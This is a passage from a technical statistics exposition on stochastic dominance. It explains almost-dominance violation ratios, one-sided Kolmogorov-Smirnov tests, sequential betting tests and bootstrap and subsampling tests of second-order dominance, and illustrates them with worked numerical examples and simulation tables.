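For D over C the limit is 2.2/1.2, or about 1.83. Everyone who values no unit between 3 and 16 more than 1.83 times as much as another prefers D or is indifferent. People who exceed this limit may prefer either option. For someone with the utility function √x, a unit at 3 is worth 2.3 times as much as a unit at 16, and they still prefer D. For someone with logarithmic utility, it is worth 5.3 times as much, and they prefer C.

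In the example with the million, the limit is about 99 million. That limit excludes people who don't value extra money beyond some level, since their lowest marginal utility is zero, but it includes almost everyone else.

The class can also exclude ordinary preferences. It excludes logarithmic utility for every positive ε when outcomes can come arbitrarily close to zero, because the value of an extra unit then grows without limit. Leshno and Levy consider an old dispute about whether long-term investors should hold more stocks. Each year, stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% with probability 0.9, and bonds return 7% with probability 0.4 and 9% with probability 0.6. Stocks don't dominate bonds over any horizon, because stocks that return 5% every year end up behind bonds. But the violation ratio falls from about 0.06 for one year to 0.006 for two, and approaches zero as the horizon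 grows. Leshno and Levy conclude that most long-term investors would prefer stocks.

However, if returns in different years are independent and have the same distribution, an investor whose utility is a power of final wealth makes the same choice at every horizon. Such an investor, if cautious enough, prefers bonds even over fifty years. Leshno and Levy regard such preferences as extreme, but concede that the label is rather subjective.

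Choosing ε is also a matter of judgement. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, distinguish the violation ratio, which is a property of the two distributions, from ε, the largest ratio an analyst will accept. Other writers tend to confuse the two. Leshno and Levy suggest setting ε by experiment. People choose between an option that pays 9, 15, 30 or a top prize and one that pays 5, 20, 25 or 30, with equal chances for each payoff. The researcher raises the top prize until, say, 95% choose the first option, and then calculates the violation ratio. With a top prize of 50, the first-order violation ratio is 0.15.

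### Scale and transitivity

Unlike the KS distance, the violation ratio depends on the scale used for the outcomes. Taking logarithms raises the violation ratio for D over C from 0.35 to 0.59, so C is now closer to dominating D than D is to dominating C. In the example with the million, taking logarithms raises the ratio from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 3,100. An analyst who reports a violation ratio should justify the choice of scale, as with second-order dominance.

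The violation ratio has an advantage when there are several options. If X almost dominates Y and Y almost dominates Z, both at the same ε, then X almost dominates Z at that ε, because the same class of people agrees on both comparisons. This does not hold for a fixed limit on the KS distance. With a limit of 0.2, C comes close enough to dominating A, and A to dominating D, but the distance of C over D is 0.4, since it can be as large as the sum of the other two distances. Müller and Wiesel therefore consider such limits useful for measuring departure from dominance, but not for ranking options to make decisions.

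They also show that almost dominance is stable. If the means differ, a slight change to one distribution can raise the ratio only slightly. For example, lowering all of D's outcomes by 0.1 raises the ratio of D over C from 0.35 to 0.37. This stability makes almost dominance easier to test on samples than strict dominance.

Müller and Wiesel extend the method to outcomes with several parts, such as the sunshine in each of the 24 hours of a day. When each outcome is a single number, their coefficient is the wrong area divided by the right area. In their comparison of Rome with the German town of Siegen, the coefficient stayed between 0.11 and 0.16 for each year from 2004 to 2024. Rome therefore does not dominate Siegen, but in every year its distribution is better for anyone who values no unit of sunshine more than about six times as much as another, whatever the hour.

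### Equal means and second-order violations

The right area minus the wrong area is the difference between the means. Baíllo and colleagues use this to write the violation ratio of X over Y as

ε₀ = ½ × (1 − (mean of X − mean of Y) / (area between the curves))

The ratio is below ½ exactly when X has the higher mean. As ε approaches ½, the limit on marginal utilities approaches 1 and the class shrinks toward people with straight-line utility functions, so using a threshold near ½ is nearly the same as ranking options by their means.

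The ratio is ½ whenever the two options have equal means. It is ½ for a sure 5 against a coin toss between 4.99 and 5.01, and also for a sure 5 against a coin toss between 0 and 10. It is ½ for A and C too, although every risk-averse person prefers C. Comparing such options requires a second-order version of the ratio.

Leshno and Levy defined almost second-order dominance by limiting how unevenly marginal utility may fall. At every outcome x, the rate of fall, −u″(x), may be at most 1/ε − 1 times its lowest value. They measured the violation by the area between the CDFs, counting only outcomes where X has both the higher CDF and the larger expected shortfall.

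Tzeng and colleagues found that this area condition doesn't guarantee that everyone in the class prefers the same option. In their counterexample, X pays 2 with probability ¾ and 5 with probability ¼, and Y pays 1 with probability ¼ and 3 with probability ¾. X has the higher mean, 2.75 against 2.5. The Leshno-Levy violation is 0.25 out of a total area of 1.25, so ε is 0.2 and the limit is 4. A person whose marginal utility falls by 1 per unit up to an outcome of 2.5, by 4 per unit between 2.5 and 4, and by 1 per unit from 4 to 5 is within this limit. But that person prefers Y, whose expected utility is 3/16 higher.

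Tzeng and colleagues corrected the definition by using the expected-shortfall curves, I_X and I_Y, in place of the CDFs. The second-order violation ratio is the area between the curves where I_X is above I_Y, divided by the total area between them. The definition also requires X's mean to be at least as high as Y's. In the counterexample, I_X is above I_Y between 2.5 and 4, where the area between them is 3/16, and the total area is ½. The ratio is 0.375 instead of 0.2, and the limit is 1.67 instead of 4. With this change, the equivalence with the class of people holds.

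The corrected ratio needs a stated range of outcomes. Above the highest outcome, the gap between the two shortfall curves stays equal to the difference between the means, so the area between them keeps growing as the range widens. Extending the range in the counterexample from 5 to 10 lowers the ratio from 0.375 to 0.11 without changing either option. The utility functions must then meet the limit all the way up to 10. Baíllo and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the means are equal and the variances are finite.

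According to *A note on almost stochastic dominance* (2013), the corrected second-order definition matches expected utility, which the original does not, but it loses the original's guarantee that almost first-order dominance implies almost second-order dominance. C and D are an example. At ε = 0.4, D almost dominates C at first order, since the ratio is 0.35. It does not at second order, since the corrected ratio on the range from 3 to 16 is 5.8/8.3, or 0.70.

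The difference is due to a person with the utility function −(16 − x)². Their marginal utility falls at a constant rate, so the second-order class includes them at every ε. The first-order class always excludes them because their marginal utility reaches zero at 16. They choose C because its expected utility is −102, compared with −108.6 for D.

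## The one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of first-order dominance

The one-sided KS distance reliably indicates dominance only when it is computed from the true distributions, which an analyst rarely knows. The distance between two samples is nearly always positive, because their empirical curves differ by chance even when both options have the same distribution. The one-sided KS test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the one observed.

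### From two samples to a p-value

The analyst starts with the null hypothesis that X dominates Y and looks for evidence against it. Suppose the data are n independent observations of X and m of Y. The test statistic is the one-sided KS distance between the two empirical CDFs:

D⁺ = max [F̂_X(x) − F̂_Y(x)]

The hats mark curves built from data. The maximum runs over all outcomes x, but the curves change only at observed values, so computing the gap at each distinct value in the combined sample is enough, as Linton, Maasoumi and Whang (2003) point out in *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes*.

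To judge whether D⁺ is large, the analyst compares it with the distances that arise when X and Y have the same distribution F. In that case the gap at a fixed x has a mean of zero and a variance of F(x)(1 − F(x)) × (1/n + 1/m). Multiplying the gap by √(nm/(n+m)) cancels the last factor, so the scaled gap varies by the same amount at every sample size. In the late 1930s the mathematician Nikolai Smirnov found how the scaled maximum behaves in large samples from a continuous distribution. The result is a simple p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one:

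p = exp(−2 × nm/(n+m) × (D⁺)²)

The analyst rejects dominance at the 5% level if p is below 0.05. With 100 observations of each option, nm/(n+m) is 50 and p equals 0.05 when D⁺ is about 0.173. D⁺ is always a multiple of 0.01 with these sample sizes, so it must reach 0.18, where p is 0.039, for the analyst to reject dominance.

The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, and is about 0.055 with 1,000 observations of each option. Extra data on only one option help much less. With 1,000 observations of X and 100 of Y, the threshold is 0.128, and more observations of X alone could not lower it below 0.122.

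Real violations can be smaller than these thresholds. In the example of the two training programmes, the new programme's curve is never more than 0.044 above the old one's. To have an 80% chance of rejecting dominance by the new programme, researchers would need about 2,200 athletes in each programme.

An analyst usually runs the test in both directions. Rejecting dominance in both directions is evidence that the curves cross. If neither test rejects dominance, the samples may be too small to show a difference.

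### Why equal distributions are the hardest case

The test calculates the p-value by assuming that X and Y have the same distribution, but the null hypothesis also includes every case where X is better. The p-value is still valid in those cases because large values of D⁺ are most likely when the distributions are equal.

To see this, suppose X dominates Y, and generate each observation of X by drawing a random number p between 0 and 1 and taking Q_X(p). Now replace each observation with Q_Y(p), using the same p. Since Q_Y(p) is never higher than Q_X(p), no observation rises, so the first sample's empirical curve never moves down and D⁺ can't fall. Both samples now come from Y's distribution, so D⁺ is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold when the two distributions are equal as when X dominates Y.

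The chance of wrongly rejecting dominance is about 5% when the two distributions are equal, which statisticians call the least favourable case. It is lower when they differ, often much lower. In large samples, only the outcomes where the true curves coincide affect this chance, because everywhere else the true gap is negative and the noise becomes too small to obscure it. This follows from a 1973 theorem by Raghavachari, which del Barrio and colleagues restate.

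Suppose the two curves touch only at a shared median. The scaled gap there has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the test's 5% threshold of 1.22 is 2.45 standard deviations, and the chance of a false rejection is about 0.7%. If the curves touch only at the ends, that chance falls towards zero as the samples grow.

This caution reduces the test's power. When X is much better over most of the range and slightly worse over a small part, the test statistic still has to exceed a threshold designed for curves that coincide everywhere. In *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance*, Beare and Clarke (2022) recover some of the lost power in a related test by estimating from the data where the curves coincide and adjusting the threshold by resampling.

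### Counting paths

For small samples of equal size, we can find the exact p-value by counting. If the X and Y samples each have n observations from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero. Sorting all 2n observations from lowest to highest and recording only whether each is an X or a Y gives one of C(2n, n) equally likely sequences, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

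The sequence defines a path that starts at height 0, goes up by 1 at each X and down by 1 at each Y. After any observation, the height is the number of Xs so far minus the number of Ys so far, which is n times the gap F̂_X − F̂_Y at that point. So D⁺ is at least k/n exactly when the path reaches height k. Every path ends at 0, since there are as many Xs as Ys.

To count the paths that reach height k, take each one and flip all its steps after it first gets there, turning ups into downs and downs into ups. The original path went from k down to 0, so the flipped path goes from k up to 2k. Conversely, any path of 2n steps that ends at 2k must pass through k, and flipping it after that point gives back a path that ends at 0. The two sets therefore have the same size. A path that ends at 2k has n + k ups and n − k downs, so there are C(2n, n+k) of them, and

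P(D⁺ ≥ k/n) = C(2n, n+k) / C(2n, n)

Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, credit the exact distribution to Gnedenko and Korolyuk, who published it in 1951.

Smirnov's formula follows when n is large. The ratio is a product of k factors, (n − i + 1)/(n + i) for i from 1 to k, and each factor is close to exp(−(2i − 1)/n). The odd numbers from 1 to 2k − 1 add up to k², so the product is close to exp(−k²/n). This equals exp(−n(D⁺)²), the large-sample p-value for two samples of size n.

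The table compares the two for five observations of each option, where there are 252 possible sequences.

| D⁺ at least | Sequences | Exact p-value | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 0.476 | 0.449 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 0.179 | 0.165 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

With so few data, D⁺ must reach 0.8 before the analyst can reject dominance at the 5% level.

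### A test that misses the wrong direction

Suppose the five observations of X are 1.2, 2.9, 3.1, 4.8 and 6.0, and those of Y are 2.2, 3.9, 5.1, 6.3 and 7.7. Y is higher at every rank, so Y's sample dominates X's. An analyst who tests the claim that X dominates Y might therefore expect a clear rejection.

The sorted sequence is X Y X X Y X Y X Y Y, and the heights of the path are 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The maximum is 2, so D⁺ is 2/5 = 0.4 and the p-value is 120/252, or about 0.48. The test therefore does not reject the claim that X dominates Y, although the X value is smaller than the Y value at every rank. It does not reject the claim that Y dominates X either, since that distance is 0 and the p-value is 1. If both samples had 20 observations and D⁺ were still 0.4, the exact p-value would be 0.041 and the test would reject dominance by X at the 5% level.

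The path count also shows how often a perfect ranking arises by chance. Y's sample dominates X's when the path never goes below 0, and X's dominates Y's when it never goes above 0. The probability of never going above 0 is

1 − C(2n, n+1)/C(2n, n) = 1 − n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1)

By symmetry, the probability of never going below 0 is the same. Two samples from identical distributions therefore show perfect dominance in either direction with probability 2/(n+1), which is 33% for samples of five, 9.5% for samples of 20 and about 2% for samples of 100. This agrees with the result for Galton's rank check that all counts of reversed ranks from 0 to n are equally likely, since perfect dominance means a count of 0 or n.

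### From equality to dominance

Smirnov, Gnedenko and Korolyuk worked out how the distance behaves when two distributions are equal. In a 1989 paper, the economist Daniel McFadden used the one-sided distance to test for first- and second-order dominance. Beare and Clarke date the econometric literature on the subject from that paper. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, extended the approach to any chosen order of dominance, mainly to compare income distributions.

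A test is consistent if its chance of detecting any true violation approaches 1 as the samples grow. The one-sided KS test is consistent because D⁺ converges to the true one-sided distance while the threshold shrinks towards zero. A test that compares the curves at only a few chosen outcomes is not consistent, because a violation may lie between those outcomes.

Bugni, Canay and Kim (2025) adapt the statistic to test dominance at a particular value of another variable, for example by comparing the wages of two groups of workers with the same experience. Their threshold doesn't depend on the data, so no resampling is necessary.

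### Ties

Smirnov's formula and the path count hold for continuous outcomes, where ties have probability zero. But people round harvests to the nearest tenth of a tonne, and simulated losses are often exactly zero, so ties occur. When an X and a Y share a value, the analyst must measure the gap only after both curves have jumped. Otherwise two samples that each contain only the value 3 could appear to have a gap of 1, the largest possible.

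Ties make the test more conservative. Rounding continuous data removes some of the points where the gap could have reached its maximum and adds none, so D⁺ can only fall or stay the same, and the usual p-value is then too high. A yes-or-no outcome is the extreme case, because it leaves only one gap, the difference between the two shares of "no". In large samples from equal distributions, a nominal 5% test then rejects at most about 0.7% of the time. The figure is the same for curves that touch only at the median, because there too only one gap matters.

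### Paired and repeated observations

The formulas also require the two samples to be independent. An engineer who runs two designs through the same thousand simulated winters has paired data, because a harsh winter affects both results.

Pairing changes the variance of the gap. Where both curves have height u, the scaled gap has variance u − C(u,u), where C(u,u) is the probability that both members of a pair fall in the lowest fraction u of their distributions. For independent samples, C(u,u) is u², which gives the usual u(1 − u). If the two results tend to rise and fall together, C(u,u) is larger and the gap varies less, so the test is too cautious. In the extreme case where two designs give identical results every winter, D⁺ is zero in every sample.

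The opposite case, where one option does best exactly when the other does worst, is more dangerous because the test rejects too often. If the two options have the same distribution, the scaled gap in large samples behaves like a random walk over half a unit of time. It is then twice as likely to exceed a threshold c as a normal variable with mean zero and variance ½. The nominal 5% test wrongly rejects about 8% of the time, and the nominal 1% test about 3%.

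More data don't help, because these calculations don't depend on the sample size. Beare and Clarke show that pairing changes the large-sample distribution of their related statistic, which uses the area between the curves, in a way that depends on the unknown link between the paired values. Tables for independent samples therefore don't apply. The simplest remedy is to take X from one half of the runs and Y from the other half, which restores independence but discards half of the data.

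Dependence within one sample over time is often worse. If each monthly value is nearly a copy of the previous one, so that every distinct value appears about four times, the empirical curves contain only a quarter as much information as they would with independent observations. The true p-value is then the fourth root of the calculated one, and a nominal 5% test wrongly rejects 47% of the time. If each value appears twice, the rate is 22%. For the same reason, an analyst who repeats observations to make two samples the same size must still use the original n and m in the formula.

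In 1991 Klecan, McFadden and McFadden worked out how the distance behaves when observations depend on earlier ones, but according to Linton and colleagues, the 1991 proof that the thresholds were correct covered only observations that are independent over time. Linton and colleagues propose thresholds that allow for both kinds of dependence, and obtain them by recomputing the statistic on many smaller parts of the data. Their method also handles outcomes already adjusted for other factors, such as incomes after removing the influence of age and education.

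Sometimes both curves come from a single sample. In *Nonparametric tests for stochastic dominance between linear combinations of risks*, Lando and Oliveira (2026) study whether pooling insurance losses makes the average loss larger in the sense of first-order dominance, which can happen when the losses have no finite mean. They estimate the distributions of the single loss and the pooled loss from the same claims, and derive new thresholds because the two-sample formulas fail.

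### Several comparisons at once

The p-value for D⁺ already accounts for the search over outcomes, because it is calculated for the largest gap, but it does not account for testing several pairs of options. Four options give twelve ordered pairs, and an analyst who tests each at 5% may have a much higher than 5% chance of at least one false rejection.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of tests. Running each of twelve tests at 5%/12, or about 0.42%, keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%, however the tests depend on one another. With 100 observations of each option, the threshold for D⁺ rises from 0.173 for one test to 0.234 for twelve. Ten options give 90 ordered pairs and a threshold of 0.274. The increase is modest because the threshold depends on the number of tests only through the square root of a logarithm.

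McFadden's 1989 test and the 1991 test by Klecan and colleagues use a single null hypothesis for a whole list of options, that at least one option dominates another. The statistic is the smallest one-sided distance over all ordered pairs, and rejection means every option belongs in the undominated set.

This test needs no Bonferroni correction. If X dominates Y, the smallest distance can exceed the ordinary 5% threshold only if the distance of X over Y does, which happens at most 5% of the time. For example, the smallest distance among A, C and D is 0.2. If this came from 100 independent observations of each, the p-value would be at most 0.018, and the analyst could conclude that none of the three dominates another. Adding B reduces the smallest distance to 0, because A dominates B.

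McFadden assumed the options are independent. Klecan and colleagues instead assumed they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Linton and colleagues consider both assumptions plainly false in many applications, such as comparing incomes before and after tax or the returns of funds in connected markets.

### Testing while the data arrive

All of these tests require the analyst to fix the sample size in advance. If an analyst checks the p-value after every batch of simulation runs and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, each check adds another chance of a false rejection. The overall probability of a false rejection then rises above 5%.

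In 1968 Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins solved this problem by raising the threshold at every sample size. They used the exact distribution of D⁺ to make the chances of a false rejection at all sample sizes add up to less than 5%. The drawback is that the thresholds are much higher. With 100 observations of each option, one of them is 0.327 instead of 0.173.

Arnold and colleagues use a sequence of bets instead. Suppose someone claims that X dominates Y. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1, picks an outcome z and stakes a fraction λ of that wealth on each new pair of observations. The sceptic wins the stake if X is at most z and Y is above it, loses it if the reverse happens, and otherwise keeps it. Each pair therefore multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

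1 + λ[1(X ≤ z) − 1(Y ≤ z)]

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The expected value of this factor is 1 + λ[F_X(z) − F_Y(z)]. If the claim is true, it is at most 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make money with any z or λ.

Ville's inequality (1939) turns this into a test. If wealth starts at 1 and can't be expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, a sceptic who stops on reaching 20 has average wealth of at most 1, so this can happen at most one time in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every pair and reject dominance at the 5% level as soon as wealth reaches 20.

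How quickly this happens depends on the size of the stake. Let p be the chance that the sceptic wins a round and q the chance of losing it. Wealth grows fastest in the long run when λ maximises p log(1 + λ) + q log(1 − λ), which gives λ = (p − q)/(p + q). The difference p − q equals F_X(z) − F_Y(z), but p and q depend on the joint distribution of X and Y. The table shows three cases in which F_X(z) − F_Y(z) is 0.2, with the approximate number of pairs needed for wealth to reach 20 at its long-run growth rate.

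| Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Best stake λ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 57 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 88 |

Running both options through the same simulated winters can speed up this test by making the first row more likely. The error guarantee holds for any dependence between X and Y, because the expected factor depends only on their separate distributions. It also holds for discrete outcomes.

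In practice the analyst knows neither the best stake nor the best outcome z. Arnold and colleagues estimate the stake from earlier pairs only, and keep it below 1 so that a single loss can't wipe out the sceptic's wealth. They spread the wealth over many outcomes and put more on those where the earlier data show the largest gap relative to its uncertainty. In one simulation, they started with outcomes at which X's curve was not above Y's. The version that kept betting on these outcomes never gained evidence, while the versions that moved their bets did almost as well as when they started with good outcomes.

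They also compared the method with three fixed-sample tests that use resampling. Y was uniform between 0 and 1. X had the same distribution above 0.2, but half of its probability below 0.2 was at exactly 0, so the largest gap was 0.1. All four tests were run after every pair. The betting test needed 116.7 pairs on average to reject dominance by X, and the best of the other three needed 126.0, even though repeated checking makes those three reject sooner than they validly could. When X and Y had the same distribution, the error rates of those three soon passed 5% and kept rising, while the betting test's stayed below 5%.

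Among tests that allow continuous checking, the difference was larger. In a separate run of the same example, the betting test needed 113 pairs on average, the best method based on KS distances needed 388, and the others, including Darling and Robbins's, needed between about 1,550 and 3,800. The betting test had no consistent advantage when the violation was large and covered the whole range. With X equal to 0 half the time and otherwise uniform, Darling and Robbins's test took 29 pairs, and two versions of the betting test took 30 and 19.

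Arnold and colleagues applied the method to the baseball dispute over whether batters do better when they face the same pitcher for the third time in a game. First-order dominance suits the outcomes, which range from an out to a home run, because they have an order but no agreed values. The null hypothesis was that batters' first-time results dominate their third-time results. For the pitcher Blake Snell, the sceptic's wealth was 17.4 at the end of the 2020 regular season, just short of the 20 needed to reject. It passed 100 after about 500 pairs, but had fallen to 58 by the end of 2025. The fall doesn't undo the rejection, because Ville's inequality covers the highest wealth ever reached.

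They repeated the analysis for nine other leading pitchers. With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the required wealth from 20 to 200, and Marcus Stroman's final wealth of 1,088 is well above that. For seven of the ten, the evidence was not strong at either of the two dates they report, the ends of the 2020 and 2025 seasons.

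## Testing second-order dominance

For first-order dominance, one formula turns the one-sided KS distance into a p-value for all continuous distributions. No such formula exists for second-order dominance, so an analyst has to compute a new threshold for each pair of samples. The main methods compute this threshold differently, which affects which violations they can detect.

### The largest excess shortfall

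The null hypothesis is that X dominates Y at second order, meaning that X's expected shortfall is no larger than Y's at any target. With n observations of X, the estimate of its expected shortfall below a target x is the average

Î_X(x) = (1/n) Σ max(x − X_i, 0)

The test statistic is the largest excess of X's average shortfall over Y's, scaled as before for the sample sizes n and m:

√(nm/(n+m)) × max [Î_X(x) − Î_Y(x)]

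Checking the values that occur in either sample gives the exact maximum difference between the two shortfall curves. If k observations of X are at most v and add up to T, then Î_X(v) = (kv − T)/n, so one sort and a running sum are enough to compute the curve at these values. Lee and Whang give the general formula, which uses half the average squared shortfall for third-order dominance.

Suppose the outcomes of our four options were samples. If we test whether A dominates C, the largest excess before scaling is 0.6, at targets from 5 to 7. If we test whether C dominates D, the largest excess is 1, at every target from 16 upwards. At those targets the excess always equals the difference between the sample means, so a second-order test includes a comparison of means.

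### Why no table fits every case

At first order, the variance of the gap between two empirical curves depends only on the height of the true curve, so the largest gap has the same distribution whatever continuous distribution the data come from. The second-order gap is an area, so it also depends on distances along the outcome axis. Recording harvests in kilograms instead of tonnes multiplies the gap by 1,000, and the threshold must increase by the same factor.

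Dividing the outcomes by their standard deviation removes the units, but the test's threshold still depends on the distribution's shape. If the only outcomes are 0 and 1, the gap is largest either at the bottom, where it is zero, or at the top, where it equals the difference between the means. In large samples, the 5% threshold for the scaled statistic is then 1.645 standard deviations. With more possible outcomes, the gap can also peak in between, which raises the threshold by an amount that depends on the distribution.

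The noise also grows with the target. For option A, the standard deviation of a single observation's shortfall is 0.8 at a target of 4 and 2.8 at a target of 10. A single threshold for the largest gap must allow for the noise at high targets, which makes it hard to detect violations at low outcomes, the ones that very risk-averse people care about most.

### Resampling as if the distributions were equal

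Barrett and Donald compute the threshold by simulating the case where X and Y have the same distribution. As with first-order dominance, this is the least favourable case, because the true gap is never positive under the null hypothesis and so can't raise the statistic.

One version pools the data. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the steps for a comparison of veterans and non-veterans:

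1. Compute the statistic from the two original samples.
2. Put all the observations in one pool and draw two new samples from it, with replacement and of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic from the new samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 2,000.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that exceed the original one.

The number of repetitions matters. A p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.015 with 200 repetitions and 0.005 with 2,000.

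A second version draws each new sample from its own original sample and subtracts the original gap at every target before taking the maximum. Without this recentring, the simulated gaps vary around the observed gap instead of around zero, so the observed statistic rarely looks extreme. In simulations by Linton and colleagues, a 5% test without recentring almost never rejected the null hypothesis, whether it was true or false. A third version keeps the original samples and multiplies each observation's deviation from the average by a random normal number.

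Barrett and Donald assume independent observations, independent samples and outcomes within a bounded range. Lando and Legramanti (2023), in *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance*, justify the bounded range on the grounds that the shortfall curves grow without limit. A finite variance is enough at second order, however, because the difference between two shortfall curves levels off at the difference between the means. From third order onwards, the difference between the curves can keep growing. Linton, Song and Whang (2008), in *Bootstrap Tests of Stochastic Dominance with Asymptotic Similarity on the Boundary*, cite a 2006 result that the statistic then needs a weight that shrinks at extreme outcomes.

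Simple changes to the resampling can handle dependence. If an engineer ran two designs through the same simulated winters, the bootstrap should draw winters, keeping each winter's two results together. If observations depend on earlier ones, it should draw blocks of consecutive observations.

### Subsampling

The method of Linton and colleagues computes the statistic on a block of b consecutive observations of all the options, then slides the block along by one observation and repeats. With N observations this gives N − b + 1 values, and the 5% threshold is their 95th percentile. The method doesn't assume equal distributions. Each block is a sample from the true process, so it preserves dependence between the options and over time.

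The method can detect violations because, when there is a true gap, the scaled statistic grows with the square root of the sample size. With 1,000 observations and blocks of 100, the full-sample statistic is about 3.2 times as large as in a typical block.

The weak point is the choice of block length, b. Blocks should be long enough to resemble the full sample but much shorter than it. With 50 observations and blocks of 40, there are only 11 overlapping blocks, and the threshold is the largest of 11 similar values. Linton and colleagues suggest computing thresholds for many block lengths and using their mean or median, or choosing the length around which the threshold changes least. They also recommend plotting the p-value against b to see whether b affects the conclusion.

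Their simulations used 1,000 repetitions and tested, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that at least one of two options dominates the other. In the first pair below, both options have the same lognormal distribution. In the second, the options have means of 2.8 and 1.2, but the one with the higher mean is more likely to yield less than 1, so neither dominates and the test should reject the null. The subsampling columns use the mean threshold.

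| Observations | Equal: subsampling | Equal: recentred bootstrap | Neither dominates: subsampling | Neither dominates: recentred bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8% | 5.6% | 16.8% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 5.6% | 4.6% | 91.0% | 33.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 6.5% | 99.9% | 86.0% |

The bootstrap misses many violations in the second pair because the violation lies at low outcomes, while most of the noise comes from the first option's high outcomes. But subsampling can reject too often in small samples. With 50 observations and the block length around which the threshold changed least, it rejected for 19.8% of the equal pairs, so Linton and colleagues prefer the recentred bootstrap for small samples. They also quote Barrett and Donald's own rejection rates for the equal pair, 3.2% with 50 observations and 4.4% with 500.

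The two methods can also disagree on real data. Linton and colleagues compared 3,131 daily returns on the Dow Jones and S&P 500 share indices from 1988 to 2000. Subsampling gave strong evidence against a first-order ranking, while the recentred bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.14. Neither method gave evidence against a second-order ranking.

### Resampling only where the curves touch

As in the first-order test, a threshold based on equal distributions is often too high, because it is calculated as if the two true curves coincided everywhere. Statisticians call the set of targets where the curves do coincide the contact set.

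Linton, Song and Whang (2010), in *An improved bootstrap test of stochastic dominance*, estimate the contact set from the data. Their statistic is the integral of the squared gap over all targets where X has the larger shortfall. Lee and Whang describe a simple version of the procedure, which counts a target as part of the contact set if the observed gap there is smaller than

0.75 × log(log N) / √N

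With 500 observations, this limit is about 0.061. The analyst then draws new samples, recentres the gap and integrates over the contact set, or over the whole range if the set is empty. The resulting threshold is usually lower, so the test detects more violations. In large samples, the error rate stays at or below the chosen level, uniformly over the distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis and some technical conditions. The options may depend on each other, but the observations must be independent over time. Outcomes can have an unbounded range if the test uses a weight that shrinks at extreme outcomes.

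At second order the gap has the same units as the outcomes, but the limit stays at 0.061 whatever the units. The limit is 0.061 tonnes if the harvests are in tonnes and 0.061 kilograms if they are in kilograms, which can produce very different contact sets. Dividing all outcomes by their pooled standard deviation before the test avoids this problem.

In 2016 Donald and Hsu proposed a related method, selective recentring, which keeps the largest gap as the statistic. At targets where the observed gap is clearly negative, it adds that gap to the simulated one, so those targets rarely produce the maximum. Beare and Clarke trace several later variants, including one that Zhuang and colleagues published in 2024. It combines the contact set with a statistic weighted by its variance, which addresses the uneven noise directly.

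### Comparing shares instead of amounts

Lando and Legramanti start from the running-sum check for second-order dominance. For each p, they total the lowest share p of X's outcomes and find the share Z(p) of Y's lowest outcomes that gives the same total, after adjusting for sample size. X dominates Y exactly when Z(p) is at least p for every p. They call the graph of Z the Lorenz P-P plot, after the Lorenz curve of income shares.

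Suppose we test whether A dominates C. The two lowest outcomes of A add up to 6. In C, the lowest outcome (4) plus two fifths of the next (5) gives the same total. That is 1.4 of C's 5 outcomes, so Z(0.4) = 1.4/5 = 0.28. The violation is 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.12, the largest for this pair.

One version of the test uses the largest violation, and another uses the total area of the violations. To get the p-value, the analyst resamples the data for both options, recomputes the plot, and measures how far it falls below the original. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this drop exceeds the observed violation. If the data are paired, the analyst resamples pairs.

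Changing from tonnes to kilograms doesn't affect Z, and the outcomes need no upper bound. But the outcomes can't be negative, so the method doesn't apply directly to investment returns, which can be. Adding a constant to all outcomes preserves dominance but changes Z, and can change the test's result. The theory also requires a condition slightly stronger than finite variance.

Lando and Legramanti compared their tests with Barrett and Donald's recentred bootstrap at the 10% significance level, with 500 simulated experiments per case and 500 resamples per experiment. In one case both options had a mean of 1, and the less variable one dominated. The table shows how often each test rejected the false claim that the more variable option dominates.

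| Observations of each option | Lorenz P-P, largest violation | Barrett and Donald |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 16% |
| 100 | 56% | 18% |
| 200 | 81% | 28% |
| 500 | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 88% |

The violation here is in the middle of the range. The true shortfall curves meet at the top, where the noise is greatest, because the means are equal.

The comparison is less one-sided when neither option dominates. In another case, X exceeds x with probability (1 + x^1.5)^(−1.8), and Y does so with probability (1 + x)^(−1.8). The samples were paired, with a correlation of 0.5 between the normal variables that generated them. X can't dominate because its mean is lower, 0.91 against 1.25. Y can't dominate because its expected shortfall at a target of 1 is about 0.08 larger than X's. Both claims in the table are therefore false, and a good test should reject them.

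| Observations of each option | "X dominates": Lorenz P-P | "X dominates": Barrett and Donald | "Y dominates": Lorenz P-P | "Y dominates": Barrett and Donald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 49% | 75% | 7% |
| 100 | 5% | 59% | 94% | 4% |
| 200 | 9% | 74% | 100% | 2% |
| 500 | 20% | 94% | 100% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The results for independent samples were similar. A rejection rate below 10% is worse than rejecting at random 10% of the time.

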